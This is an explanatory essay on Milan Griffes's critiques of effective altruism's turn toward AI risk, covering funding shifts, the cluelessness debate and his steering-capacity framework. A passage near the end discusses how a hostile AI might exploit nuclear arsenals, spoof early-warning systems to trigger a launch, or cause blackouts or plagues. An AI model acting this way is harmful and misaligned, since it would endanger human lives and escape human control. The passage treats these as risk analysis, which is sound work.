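# Milan Griffes's critiques of effective altruism's emphasis on AI risk

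## Who Milan Griffes is and what he was objecting to

Milan Griffes is a former research analyst at GiveWell, which looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar and has long been a central institution in the effective altruism (EA) movement. Since 2017 he has published doubts about how EA decides what to work on. Over the same years, the movement put a growing share of its money and attention into the dangers of artificial intelligence. His doubts bear on that choice, but the best developed of them are about the broader question of whether anyone can foresee the long-run effects of trying to save the world.

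The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell gives a standard definition of EA in *Why Not Effective Altruism?* (2023) as "the project of trying to find the best ways of helping others", and then acting on the answer. The movement dates from about 2011 and has thousands of members, who compare causes by asking how much good an extra dollar, or an extra year of someone's career, would do in each. Early on, the comparison mostly favoured global health, where the evidence was good and interventions were cheap. GiveWell once estimated that preventing a death from malaria with bednets cost around $3,500.

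Two further ideas shifted the comparison towards reducing existential risk. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently losing most of the future's value. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. If the future could hold ten trillion lives, for example, a programme that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million saves ten million lives in expectation. Saving that many with bednets, at $3,500 a life, would cost $35 billion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian can follow the maxim "Minimize existential risk!", which Griffes (2017) quotes in *What consequences?* as the clearest statement of the approach. Griffes doubts whether anyone has good grounds for the one-in-a-million figure, or can even be sure that the programme lowers the risk rather than raising it.

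Many longtermists think AI is the largest of these risks. They worry that very capable systems might pursue goals nobody intended and that people might be unable to stop them. AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their makers or users intend, and AI safety is the wider effort to prevent harm from AI. In reading Griffes, it matters that someone can accept that the danger is real and still doubt that a given project reduces it.

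Most of his criticism appeared on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Readers there vote posts and comments up or down, and the weighted sum of those votes, called karma, can be negative. A low score can reflect voters' reactions to tone as easily as to content.

### From malaria nets to AI

One commenter on the EA Forum, who joined when an early EA group had a few hundred members on Facebook, remembers that the focus then was "exclusively on global poverty". In a student group between about 2015 and 2017, the commenter found that poverty was still the main focus, with animal welfare second and AI marginal. By 2025, the commenter wrote, EA had gone "from tuberculosis to transhumanism". The commenter had fallen out with the movement over its forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can). This account overstates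 how complete the change was, but EA did shift from global poverty towards AI.

The EA Survey, which has asked members about causes since 2015, gives a steadier view. Rethink Priorities' *EAS2019 Cause Prioritization* reports that 42% of respondents to the 2019 survey had changed their main cause since joining. Of those, 57% had moved away from global poverty and 54% had moved towards the long-term future and catastrophic risks. The second group is a little under a quarter of all respondents. This is a loose measure of movement towards AI, because the category also includes pandemics and nuclear war.

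By the 2022 survey, members' priorities differed with their level of engagement. *EA Survey Cause Prioritization* found that 47% of highly engaged members gave their top rating only to a longtermist cause and 13% to a neartermist one, meaning a cause such as global health that helps those alive now. Less engaged members leaned slightly the other way, 31% neartermist to 26% longtermist. In *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, AI risks and global poverty shared the top of the ranking, and the rating for AI had risen since the previous survey. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* (2025) reports that engagement predicts a member's priorities better than anything else, with the most engaged favouring AI risks, animal welfare and building the movement. These members presumably also do more to set the movement's direction.

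Funding for AI safety has grown faster than the ratings. The largest funder of EA causes is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Griffes (2019), in *What's the best structure for optimal allocation of EA capital?*, calculated that it had supplied 78.7% of all EA grantmaking in 2017. It began funding AI safety in 2015, when very few philanthropists took the subject seriously. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its commitments to AI safety, security and the training of people for the field at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. The 2025 figure is about a third of the year's total of just over $1 billion reported in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), though the two documents may not count giving in quite the same way.

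The funder expects to commit more than $1 billion to AI alone in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. One grant, $160 million for a new alignment research organisation called Resolution, nearly equals the entire AI budget for 2024. For comparison, GiveWell announced that Coefficient Giving had set aside $175 million in 2026 for opportunities GiveWell recommends, most of them in global health.

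AI's share of funding has clearly changed, as has where funding is growing, but the evidence that AI has taken money from global health is weaker than it looks. *Historical EA funding data* (2025) first read the figures as showing a squeeze on global health to pay for AI and other longtermist work, then withdrew some of its conclusions when readers supplied missing grants. One of those readers pointed out that between 2022 and 2024 global health funding had fallen by 9% and longtermist funding by 13%. Coefficient Giving says that its giving to global health is also growing in 2026. Outside the big foundations, *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (2026) estimates that about half the money that effective-giving groups raise still goes to global health, and about 30% to global catastrophic risks. Some smaller funders favor catastrophic risks much more heavily. *SFF 2025 Funding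 by Cause Area* calculates that about 86% of the 2025 money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on catastrophic risks, went to AI.

Senior people in the movement describe the change openly. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, says in his letter that he spent most of his time there on global health and was at first sceptical that work on AI risk was as important or as tractable as his colleagues thought. Each year he half expected AI progress to slow, but it did not.

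William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of EA's founders, argued in 2025 that the movement was at a crossroads. AI safety had become a field with its own institutions, and AI safety groups were often displacing EA groups on university campuses. Some people concluded that EA was a legacy movement that would fade, while others wanted it to return to global health and animal welfare. MacAskill instead wanted EA to take on the whole transition to a world with AGI, including questions that AI safety usually leaves out, such as the welfare of AI systems, the use of AI by small groups to seize power, and the governance of space. He suggested that 30% or more of EA's teaching material might cover causes beyond the established ones, while work on the established causes continued. He also denied having left EA for AI, saying that EA's principles had led him to it.

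MacAskill's proposal would broaden the movement's concern with AI, so it offers Griffes little support on the main point. But a critic could use his admission that very few people now work on cause prioritisation, meaning working out which new problems the movement should take up, and that most focus on the problems already chosen.

### An insider's career

Griffes came from the global-health side of effective altruism. NFX's *Investing Profile* lists him as a research analyst at GiveWell from 2014 to 2016. The earliest post on his Forum page, from about 2015, is a case study of how philanthropy helped pass the Affordable Care Act, the American health-insurance law. From 2016 to 2018 he was head of risk at Sendwave, a company that lets migrants send money home. In 2018 he co-founded Atman Retreat, a psychedelic retreat business, where he stayed until 2021. He also took a master's degree in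 mental health at Johns Hopkins, advised a meditation research programme at Massachusetts General Hospital, and in 2021 became an adviser to the Qualia Research Institute, a small group that studies consciousness and what makes experiences pleasant or unpleasant.

Gavin Leech (2022), a fellow Forum writer who reposted Griffes's list of EA's blind spots, says Griffes left GiveWell to explore very neglected causes, such as psychedelics for mental health, and because he took "cluelessness" unusually seriously. Cluelessness is the condition of having no good idea whether an action's overall effects are good or bad, which would be an awkward belief for someone whose job is to rank charities by their effects. Leech offers this explanation only as his impression, and it omits Griffes's two years at Sendwave. His claim that Griffes, unlike most of EA's critics, knows the movement's central institutions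 at first hand is better supported.

Griffes became a principal at Lionheart Ventures, a venture capital firm, in June 2022, according to The Org's *Milan Griffes*. The firm says its purpose is to reduce civilisational risk, and it invests mainly in transformative AI and new mental-health technologies. He has probably left, since NFX lists him there from 2022 to 2026. The Org and a version of his Forum profile still list the post as current, but those pages look older.

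The firm invests in AI companies. F4 Fund, a site that profiles investors, lists Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in Lionheart's public portfolio. It also lists Gray Swan, which tests AI systems for security flaws, as a 2026 addition. Principals at venture firms often share in the profits, so Griffes may have had a personal financial interest in Anthropic's success, though that is a guess based on how such firms usually work. It is also unclear how such an interest would influence him, because an investor in AI might play down the dangers, while an investor in a company that presents itself as the careful AI company might want people to take them seriously.

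The dates limit how much this can explain. Griffes published his argument about cluelessness more than four years before he joined Lionheart, and his criticisms of EA's funders and his list of blind spots also predate the move. Only his posts from the second half of 2022 onwards, including his two short posts on AI from 2023 and 2025, came after he joined.

Griffes had a closer conflict of interest in mental health. In May 2019, while running a psychedelic retreat business, he argued on the Forum for psychedelics as an EA cause, though he also offered cash prizes for the best arguments against the idea.

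### What he wrote, and when

These writings matter most for his criticism of EA's priorities. He posted them all on the Forum himself, except the list of blind spots, which he wrote on Twitter and Leech copied to the Forum.

- 23 November 2017: *What consequences?*
- 21 December 2017: *"Just take the expected value" – a possible reply to concerns about cluelessness*
- 29 December 2017: *How tractable is cluelessness?*
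- 15 February 2018: *Doing good while clueless*
- 4 June 2019: *What's the best structure for optimal allocation of EA capital?*
- 25 February 2021: *Some preliminaries and a claim*
- 11 March 2021: *Feedback from where?*
- 19 March 2021: *EA capital allocation is an inner ring*
- 20 March 2021: *Ben Hoffman & Holden Karnofsky*
- 18 March 2022: *Milan Griffes on EA blindspots*
- 6 February 2023: *[Link] How effective altruists ignored risk*
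- 2 June 2023: *Some thoughts on "AI could defeat all of us combined"*
- 18 April 2025: *"AGI" considered harmful*

Only the last two are about AI, and the Forum estimates their reading times at four minutes and one minute. A third post, *[Link] How understanding valence could help make future AIs safer* (October 2020), adds three minutes. ("Valence" is the pleasantness or unpleasantness of an experience.) His posts about AI therefore take about eight minutes to read, though he also made scattered remarks elsewhere. In the 2017 essay that opens the cluelessness series, the worked example of existential-risk work going wrong is a scheme to cool the planet by spraying particles into the stratosphere. Anyone who wants a Griffes argument against AI safety has to build most of it from his general argument, and should not attribute the result to him.

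Reception of this work varied widely. *Doing good while clueless* has 46 karma and the blind spots post has 80. Of the four posts from early 2021, three ended with negative karma, including *EA capital allocation is an inner ring* at −57. The two later posts on AI drew little response, with 23 karma and no comments for the first and 10 karma and one comment for the second. His total karma on the Forum is 4,572, so voters there clearly valued much of his other writing. In 2022, Leech guessed that the disagreements had failed to persuade readers mostly because of Griffes's style, and perhaps also because his starting assumptions were so far from theirs.

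Griffes does not think AI is harmless or a distraction. His Forum profile lists three interests: understanding and spreading human "awakening", the flourishing of sentient beings, and "aligning powerful AI systems". Few people in AI safety would group these interests together, but the third is the field's central problem.

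## Whether the effects of existential-risk work can be predicted

Griffes's main argument, made in his three Forum essays of late 2017, is that most of an action's effects are indirect or come long afterwards, and that these effects do not reliably cancel out. He argues that people's beliefs about them rarely come from a model with a record of success, and that believable forecasts reach only about 30 years ahead. He concludes that people who want to do good should always assume they are missing some fact that would overturn their decision. Other Forum writers and philosophers have challenged every step of this argument, and since 2025 they have debated similar claims, using AI safety as one test case.

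### Effects that nobody counts

In *What consequences?*, Griffes divides an action's effects into three kinds. Proximate consequences happen soon, to the people or things the action is meant to affect. Indirect consequences also happen soon, but to others. Long-run consequences happen much later, to anyone or anything. When a charity hands out bednets, researchers can count the malaria cases that follow. It is harder to find out how free foreign nets affect local traders, and nobody today can observe the effects a hundred years from now.

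Griffes's example is a 2017 distribution of more than 12 million bed nets in Uganda. He suggested that it might leave rebel groups with more children to recruit, make Ugandans resent foreign aid, or help a fundamentalist Christian value system become permanent. He argued that each of these effects had some unknown probability too large to ignore and that there were many more like them, but he did not claim that any was likely.

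In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosophy paper Griffes drew on, Hilary Greaves explains why the effects of even small actions probably do not fade with time. Someone who helps an old lady across the road delays her, and everyone the two of them meet, by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds' delay almost certainly means a different child. Everything that child goes on to do is then an effect of helping the old lady. A commenter on Griffes's essay thought that most actions still matter little to the far future, while a few matter enormously. Griffes agreed, but said it was very hard to tell in advance which ones would.

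### Whether the unknown effects cancel out

Griffes thinks that people who compare charities often assume, without saying so, that the unknown good effects balance the unknown bad ones, so they can ignore both. He challenges this assumption with the example of an Austrian doctor in the 1890s who has to treat a sick infant, Adolf Hitler. Treating the child is clearly right if judged by its immediate consequences, but it may be terrible in the long run.

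A commenter replied that this example undermined Griffes's case. The baby could grow up to be a dictator or a great scientist, and the doctor has no reason to think either more likely. The two possibilities cancel out in the doctor's expectations, so he should treat the child.

The commenter was right about the example, for a reason Greaves sets out. An action's actual effects seldom cancel out. If an action has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of good, the total will typically be about 100 units from zero, because the typical distance grows with the square root of the number of effects. But before acting, nobody has more reason to expect 100 units of good than 100 units of harm, so the expected value is zero. Greaves calls this kind of uncertainty simple cluelessness and considers it harmless.

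Complex cluelessness is harder to dismiss. It arises when there are reasons to think that one option's unforeseen effects will tend to be better, other reasons to think that they will tend to be worse, and no clear way to weigh the two. Greaves's example is the effect of bednets on population. Saving children's lives probably changes population size, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. Unlike the possibilities of the dictator and the scientist, these arguments are not symmetrical, so they don't simply cancel out.

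Griffes's case therefore depends on examples of complex cluelessness, and some of his Ugandan examples are closer to that than the baby Hitler example is. He told the commenters that he was "fuzzy" on the distinction between simple and complex cluelessness. He suggested that cluelessness is simple when every consequence a person imagines has an opposite that feels about as likely, but then complained that this test was too subjective because it depends on what the person can imagine.

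### From cooling the planet to warning about AI

People who work on existential risk can judge a project by whether it makes catastrophe less likely, and leave aside most of its other effects. Griffes accepts that cluelessness is less of a problem for them than for global health charities. Greaves reached a similar practical conclusion. According to Friederich's *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, she responds to complex cluelessness by recommending work that aims at the long term from the start. But Griffes thinks people still cannot credibly estimate how much a project lowers the risk, and sometimes cannot tell whether it lowers the risk at all.

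Griffes's example is the scheme to cool the planet by spraying particles into the stratosphere. It would cost tens of billions of dollars, which a small country suffering badly from climate change could afford alone, and too much spraying could make the Earth's surface uninhabitable. If someone publicised the technique, governments might agree on rules for its use, but a government that had never heard of it might also learn how promising it looks and start a programme. Keeping it secret is not clearly safer, because secrets leak, and leaked knowledge may do more harm than public knowledge. Griffes could not say whether publicity would lower the risk on balance, though he thought a more detailed study of the strategic situation would help.

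He did not apply the example to AI, but warnings about AI could backfire in the same way. Someone who warns that AI could threaten humanity may persuade governments to regulate it and researchers to make it safe. But ambitious people also learn from the warning that AI could be enormously powerful, and some may decide to build it first. The analogy best fits early warnings, made when few people took powerful AI seriously. Every government has now heard of AI, so another warning would hardly reveal it to anyone. Work on AI risk can also backfire in other ways. For instance, some Forum commenters worry that much alignment research helps companies build more capable systems sooner.

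A simple example, which is not Griffes's, shows how easily the answer can change. Suppose that a project lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point if it succeeds and raises it by one point if it backfires. At a 60% chance of success, the expected reduction in risk is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points, which saves 20 billion lives in expectation if ten trillion future lives are at stake, as before. At a 45% chance, it is 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.1 points, an expected loss of 10 billion lives. Someone who finds every figure from 45% to 60% equally defensible cannot say whether the project helps.

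### Taking the expected value anyway

The standard reply is to make a best guess and calculate. Someone who gives 45% and 60% equal weight would use 52.5%, which makes the expected gain 0.05 points, or five billion lives. Griffes objected in his second essay that nobody can say where the best guess comes from. He wrote that people asked how they arrived at a probability will often answer that it seems about right. In this example, the estimate of five billion lives depends on the choice to weight the two guesses equally.

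Griffes took the alternative of imprecise credences from Greaves. A person with imprecise credences holds a set of probabilities because the evidence does not single out one. Greaves discusses several rules for acting on such a set. Under the most permissive rule, an option is acceptable unless some other option has a higher expected value on every probability in the set. Someone whose set runs from 45% to 60% may then go ahead with the project or not.

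Several commenters preferred the Bayesian approach, in which a probability is a degree of belief that a person revises as evidence comes in. One argued that someone with several estimates should average them, weighting each by its chance of being correct. Another said Bayesian statisticians already had good methods for this, but could not give Griffes a worked example when he asked for one.

Jesse Clifton, who had commented on Griffes's drafts, made the case against such predictions better than Griffes had. Clifton argued that a person's probabilities can be consistent with one another and still have little to do with the world. Clifton wanted probabilities to come from models with a record of predictive success, and people's guesses about the long-run future arguably do not. Another commenter added that studies of intelligence analysts had found about a quarter of key assumptions to be wrong,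 and that most scenarios depend on more than four assumptions. If each of four assumptions independently has a 25% chance of being wrong, all four hold only about 32% of the time.

Clifton's point is a good reason to trust a numerical estimate less, but a weaker reason not to use one, because donors must do something with their money, and keeping it also has unknown long-run effects.

Gregory Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, gives some evidence that rough guesses are worth having. In December 2017 he put a 10% chance on another EU country scheduling a referendum on leaving the EU or the euro before 2019, although he knew almost nothing about the politics of the 27 countries involved. Someone with imprecise credences might have included a probability above 50% in their set of probabilities, and then could not have said whether to bet against a referendum at even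 odds. Lewis would have taken the bet and won. One success proves little, but across all his forecasts his Brier score was about 0.23, compared with about 0.32 for the median forecaster on the same questions. The Brier score measures forecasting error, so zero is perfect, and always answering 50% to yes-or-no questions scores 0.5.

Lewis also distinguishes the two kinds of cluelessness by whether research would improve the guess. In simple cases, a thousand years of thought would not improve it, so trying is pointless. In complex cases the guess is fragile, meaning that an hour or a decade of research would probably change it, so research is worth doing. In the example above, a good study of past campaigns might narrow the range from 45–60% to 52–58%, and the project would then help at every figure in the range.

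Griffes could accept much of this. Lewis thinks EA has spent too much effort on easy questions, such as how many deaths bednets prevent, and too little on harder ones, such as whether economic growth is good in the long run. They disagree about how far research can answer the harder questions. Lewis could check his own forecasts, often within a year or so, but nobody has checked a forecast of the far future. He argues that the difficulties are similar in kind, since forecasters also combine doubtful inferences without knowing what they have missed. But he concedes that if research only revealed an endless series of considerations, each reversing the last, people should give up on the question and be roughly indifferent. Griffes suspects that something like this is true.

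### Unknown considerations

The third essay uses Bostrom's idea of a crucial consideration, a fact or argument that would overturn a decision if the person making it knew of it. Griffes thinks research can often uncover all the crucial considerations about a decision's indirect consequences, but not about its long-run consequences, because forecasts get worse the further ahead they reach. He doubted that anyone would soon make believable predictions of effects more than 30 years away. He argues that because the future is so large, even a small chance of a distant crucial consideration matters, so people should always act as if there were one. He calls this an ethical precautionary principle.

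This is the weakest step in the argument. Griffes does not derive the figure of 30 years, though it is plausible enough as a rough judgement. The larger problem is that a consideration nobody has thought of could favour a project as easily as count against it. Without some reason to expect unknown considerations to favour one side, they cancel in expectation, like the dictator and the scientist. Griffes did not take his principle as a reason to do nothing, since doing nothing is also a choice. He thought it favoured some kinds of work, which he tried to identify in his fourth essay.

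The step is stronger if new considerations have often reversed people's views in the past, because present views may then not deserve much confidence either. Anthony DiGiovanni makes this argument in a sequence of Forum posts on what he calls unawareness. He argues that people understand the possible consequences of their actions so crudely that they cannot justifiably call any action better for the world than any other. One of his examples of a reversal is early work to raise awareness of existential risk from AGI, which he says presumably seemed robustly good to the people doing it.

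### The AI safety movement as a test

Ben West, another Forum writer, challenged that example in *AMA* (Tremlett and DiGiovanni 2026), a question-and-answer session set up to help people write competition entries critiquing the argument. West said that people had known about the danger. Bostrom had coined the term "attention hazard" in 2011, and West remembered someone telling him at a 2015 EA conference that MIRI, one of the first organisations to work on AI risk, did more harm than good for this reason. He guessed that most people who gave the early warnings would have admitted that the warnings might do harm. If the warnings did backfire, these people had misjudged a known danger rather than been unaware of it. West also thought that EA's current debates were mostly more precise versions of those in 2016, with few big surprises.

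DiGiovanni answered that people had known of the danger only vaguely. They gave it too little weight because they did not see specifically how harm could come about, and he counts that as evidence for his view. But this answer fits almost any mistake, since people rarely foresee in detail how their plans will fail. When West asked for the clearest case of a reversal, DiGiovanni suggested one from animal welfare. Campaigners who persuaded people to eat less beef had thought this clearly good, until they considered that people might eat many more small animals instead. He conceded that equally clear cases were harder to find in longtermist work, where people admit great uncertainty from the start.

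The disagreement matters for Griffes's argument because research can correct a misjudged danger, as Lewis hopes, but may never uncover one that nobody has imagined. The disagreement does not establish whether the early warnings about AI did more good than harm, since that would require knowing how AI would have developed without them.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who thinks that several of the AI safety movement's actions have backfired, is more hopeful. He compares the movement to an adolescent. He thinks it has also had successes, and that the value of its work so far may depend mostly on what its members learn from it. He asked DiGiovanni whether people would still be clueless about founding such movements if they had a theory of politics and society as good as 20th-century economics. DiGiovanni thought they would, because a movement that succeeds in improving the far future is too unlike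 the cases such a theory would cover. In the 2026 session, he allowed that enough information and modelling could in principle end the cluelessness, and that people were probably getting slightly better at predicting the long term. But he did not expect skill at forecasting a few years ahead to carry over to the far future.

Ngo is surely right about some effects. Campaigners can find out within a few years whether a law passed, or whether their warnings inspired someone to start a rival AI company. They get no such feedback on whether they have made extinction less likely, so they can still be wrong about the risk even after learning a lot about politics.

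The argument has influenced at least one person's choice of work. In a discussion published with *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me*, a reader who works on animal welfare said they would have been significantly more likely to work on AI safety without DiGiovanni's posts. The post objects that people should at least be able to justify learning more, even if they cannot yet choose between projects.

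In his essays, Griffes judges projects by whether they improve humanity's chances of survival. Some sceptics go further. In an exchange with Griffes recorded in *All of Milan Griffes's Comments + Replies*, Jim Buhler doubted that anyone could know whether survival itself would be good in the long run, or even whether better prediction would be. Griffes asked how Buhler then decided where to put his effort. Buhler answered that he was looking for other guides to action and trying to reduce animal suffering in the short term.

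### Hard questions and hopeless ones

In *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, Chappell (2026) thinks that DiGiovanni confuses difficulty with cluelessness. Fallibilism here means using one's best judgement while accepting that it may be wrong. Someone can be deeply unsure what to do and still expect further thought to help. Cluelessness in the philosophical sense means that nobody could realistically reach a reasonable judgement, however carefully they investigated, and Chappell finds that claim far too strong. He is more confident that starting a nuclear war would be bad for the world than that DiGiovanni's premises are all true. He adds that the evidence may support a particular probability even when nobody can describe a procedure for finding it.

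He also proposes a rule of thumb that actions which look good in the short run are more likely to be good than bad in the long run. There will be exceptions, but he thinks it would be strange to expect most actions that do good in the short term to do harm in the long term.

A commenter asked why anyone should trust Chappell over an "Anti-Richard" who judges that nuclear war would be good on balance, perhaps because the survivors would be more peaceful. The commenter argued that people can trust their sense that jumping off a cliff is deadly because evolution weeded out those who thought otherwise, but that nothing comparable has tested anyone's judgement about the whole of the future. Chappell replied that a sceptic can raise the same doubt about any belief, including the belief that the future will resemble the past, and that people ultimately have to look at the claims themselves and judge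 which are more credible.

Chappell has the stronger argument about nuclear war, but his rule of thumb supports bednets more than it supports AI safety work. The visible effect of a bednet is that a child lives, which almost everyone agrees is good. The visible effects of a campaign about AI are articles, laws, new researchers and perhaps new competitors, and people disagree about whether those make the world safer. Anyone who accepts the rule therefore has some reason to reverse Griffes's ranking and regard existential-risk work as the harder case.

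### A danger inside the 30-year horizon

Griffes's 30-year limit matters less if the danger is close. In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes the best human AI researchers in 2027. Even if that date is 20 years too early, the event falls within 30 years of Griffes's essay. Much of the case for AI safety then depends on whether a project makes a catastrophe in the next decade or two less likely, which is the sort of question Griffes thought people might be able to answer. A participant in the 2026 session similarly suggested that people may be able to justify probabilities for the next 10 to 50 years but still be unable to escape the problem for the far future. Extinction is also unusual because one of its long-run effects is easy to foresee, namely that there would be no more people.

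But an event can be near and still be hard to predict. Forecasters have moved their published dates for such AI by years, sometimes within a short time. If well-informed people can change their minds this much about the near future, 30 years may be far too long a limit for predictions about AI. AI that speeds up research could shorten that limit further by making the world change faster than it did in the decades from which people learned to forecast.

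The effects of humanity's survival extend further into the future than anyone can predict. A project might prevent extinction in the 2030s and also help determine who controls the most powerful AI systems, or what values they spread over the following thousand years. Someone who accurately forecast when those systems will arrive still would not know whether the project's influence would be good.

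## What Griffes would prioritise, and where AI safety stands in it

In *Doing good while clueless*, the last essay of his cluelessness series, Griffes proposed that people help later generations deal with problems nobody can foresee today. He recommended five kinds of work, one of which was reducing existential risk, including the risk from AI.

### A ship without a map

Griffes compared civilisation to a spacecraft whose crew are looking for a star system to settle. Every promising system is far away, and the crew know very little about the space in between. They cannot plan the whole route in advance, so they depend on what Griffes calls steering capacity, which has five parts:

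- Intent: the crew have a clear idea of what they are looking for.
- Coordination: they can agree on where to go.
- Wisdom: they can tell a promising system from a poor one, and recognise threats.
- Capability: their ship is powerful enough to get there.
- Predictive power: they can see far enough ahead to avoid obstacles.

Griffes gives higher priority to projects whose main known effects improve steering capacity. Nobody knows a project's long-run effects, so he thinks it is best to leave future people better able to handle whatever happens.

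He named five kinds of work that pass this test: finding out what matters morally, improving governance, improving forecasting, reducing existential risk, and increasing the number of well-intentioned, highly capable people. He guessed that moral understanding and forecasting deserved the highest priority, but held this view very weakly. His examples included prediction markets and new communities at sea. He also suggested that psychedelics might improve the intentions of capable people who had not thought much about what matters, and he co-founded his psychedelic retreat business the same year.

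Griffes described existential-risk work as steering around large obstacles. He made no argument about AI, but he called Forum writer Larks's annual review of AI safety work "excellent".

Griffes listed global health and animal welfare as causes to "deprioritize, maybe". He thought supporters of bednets would have to show that the nets make societies more stable or cooperative, because saving lives now was not enough to make them a priority. Farm animals cannot help steer humanity's course, so a campaign for them would need another justification, such as widening people's moral concern. In a later comment, he wrote that extra money for animal welfare probably had far better knock-on effects than extra money for global health.

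Anyone who followed the essay in 2018 would therefore have moved money from global health to existential risk, which is roughly the direction EA took. Griffes objects to EA's concentration and confidence. He wanted people to pursue many different ideas for doing good at once, and to keep each one reversible in case they later decided it was doing harm. He did not say how much money should go to AI, so the essay can't be used to judge whether AI's present share is too large.

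Reversibility is a hard condition to meet, and Griffes did not apply it to AI. A funder can stop paying for a research programme, but it cannot take back a published method or a warning that has inspired someone to found a rival AI company. Some of the priorities he favours have the same problem, since people who become more capable will stay that way even if their intentions turn out to be bad. Caution can also have irreversible results if it allows a preventable extinction.

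### Objections to the plan

One commenter asked how anyone could know which projects improve steering capacity. A project that seems to make future leaders wiser might, by Griffes's own precautionary principle, do nothing or make them more foolish. The commenter suspected that people need some clue before they can get more.

The objection is weakest against forecasting, because forecasters can soon check whether a training method has made their short-range predictions more accurate. There is no comparable test for wisdom or good intentions, and a group that misjudges what matters will probably misjudge its own progress too.

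In the analogy, the crew's map is merely incomplete, but in August 2025 Jim Buhler went further and doubted that anyone could map the far future at all. If so, a well-intentioned crew might, for all anyone knows, do worse than a badly intentioned one. Griffes asked what alternative Buhler preferred, and Buhler knew of none that escaped the problem.

Griffes's question is fair, because people have to choose somehow. But it does not answer Buhler, since the five attributes could be a useless guide even if nobody has a better one. The same question also applies to Griffes's own scepticism of expected values.

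Another commenter thought wisdom and predictive power were the same. Griffes answered that predictive power means seeing what is coming, while wisdom means judging whether it is good or bad by one's own values. He agreed that all five attributes were interrelated and did not think anyone could usefully distinguish them sharply.

The same commenter raised a more serious problem about how the attributes combine. Bostrom has a similar model with three parts, technology, insight and coordination. The order of progress matters in his model, because a civilisation is safer if its insight and coordination improve before its technology becomes very powerful. Griffes did not explain whether extra capability is good when wisdom lags behind. This matters a great deal for AI, which may add much more capability than wisdom. Someone could use his framework to argue for building AI faster, because it makes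 the ship more powerful, or for slowing down, because the crew cannot yet see where they are going.

Griffes had also compared his portfolio to Open Philanthropy's "hits-based giving", which means backing many promising projects in the expectation that most will fail. The commenter replied that a funder could accept that much risk and still put everything into one cause. The commenter thought a better reason for variety would be that civilisation needs a minimum amount of every attribute. For example, a funder might have six units of effort to divide among three attributes. If the attributes add up, every division gives 6. If they multiply, two units for each gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, while putting all six into one gives 6 × 0 × 0 = 0.

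Even then, funding a variety of projects does not solve the problem of cluelessness. Ten projects that are each as likely to do a unit of harm as a unit of good have a combined expected value of zero, the same as one such project. They are worth starting if the funder can identify the harmful ones early and stop them. Reversibility therefore helps only people who get feedback, which is scarce in work on extinction risk.

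Another commenter pointed out that some direct action is urgent, and that acting is sometimes the best way to learn. Griffes could agree, since he recommends work on existential risk as well as slower projects such as training people to think clearly. But the sooner dangerous AI arrives, the weaker the case for the slower projects. If it arrives within ten years, today's students may learn to think clearly too late to do anything about it.

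### The 2022 list

Leech's *Milan Griffes on EA blindspots* lists 22 points that Griffes called feedback EA "basically can't hear". Many are about the movement's leaders, funders and critics, but several are about what EA should work on, including Griffes's older claim that cluelessness is a severe challenge to longtermism. Leech disagreed that EA was wrongly ignoring most of them, though he thought most deserved somewhat more attention.

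Griffes's boldest point about AI is that nuclear safety is as important as AI alignment, and that nuclear weapons may add to the risk from AI "via overhang". When a reader wanted to hear more, Griffes pointed to a comment thread explaining the term. The idea is that nuclear missiles already exist, and a powerful AI could manipulate them for its own ends. A defender of the idea added that launching an existing missile takes far fewer steps than building one and a system to launch it.

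One critic in the thread replied that AI is dangerous because it could become smarter than people, and that a smart enough AI would invent better weapons, such as microscopic machines that copy themselves. Another thought that an AI able to seize the nuclear arsenal would already be unstoppable. But a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk pointed out that a less advanced AI could trick a government into launching, without seizing the arsenal, by feeding false signals into early-warning systems.

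The disagreement is largely about how capable an AI would be when it turned hostile. Suppose a fairly crude AI had a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe in a world with nuclear weapons and 5% in a world without them. Disarmament would then remove three quarters of the risk. For a vastly more capable AI, the figures might be 95% and 94%, and disarmament would hardly matter. One commenter thought disarmament would make little difference even in the nearer term, because an AI could cause long blackouts or release an engineered plague almost as easily as it could use nuclear weapons.

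Leech called the nuclear point important and neglected. He knew of at least three people thinking about it and thought dozens more would be worthwhile, though he warned that his estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten.

Other work gives the point some support. *Military Artificial Intelligence as Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, apparently a chapter that the Cambridge researcher was then helping to write, considers autonomous weapons unlikely to cause a global catastrophe and rates the combination of AI and nuclear weapons as much more dangerous. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that governments are unlikely to let machines decide on a launch, but that AI makes people more likely to start a nuclear war, through arms races, miscalculation and the speed of machines. Both give reasons to work on nuclear safety, but neither shows that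 it is as important as alignment.

Leech also considered Griffes's point about the Long Reflection important and neglected. The Long Reflection is a proposal that humanity first make itself safe, then spend a long time working out what to value before doing anything irreversible. Griffes thought the paths towards it were "most likely totalitarian". He did not explain why, but one obvious reason is that somebody would have to stop every country and company from going ahead early. A government strong enough to do that might be impossible to remove, so trying to keep humanity's options open could itself have an irreversible result.

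A commenter replied that this would be familiar to anyone who had read Bostrom on the "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that some future technology could be so destructive that only very strong policing or global government would prevent disaster. Leech knew of at least two people working on the problem and thought it merited about two dozen.

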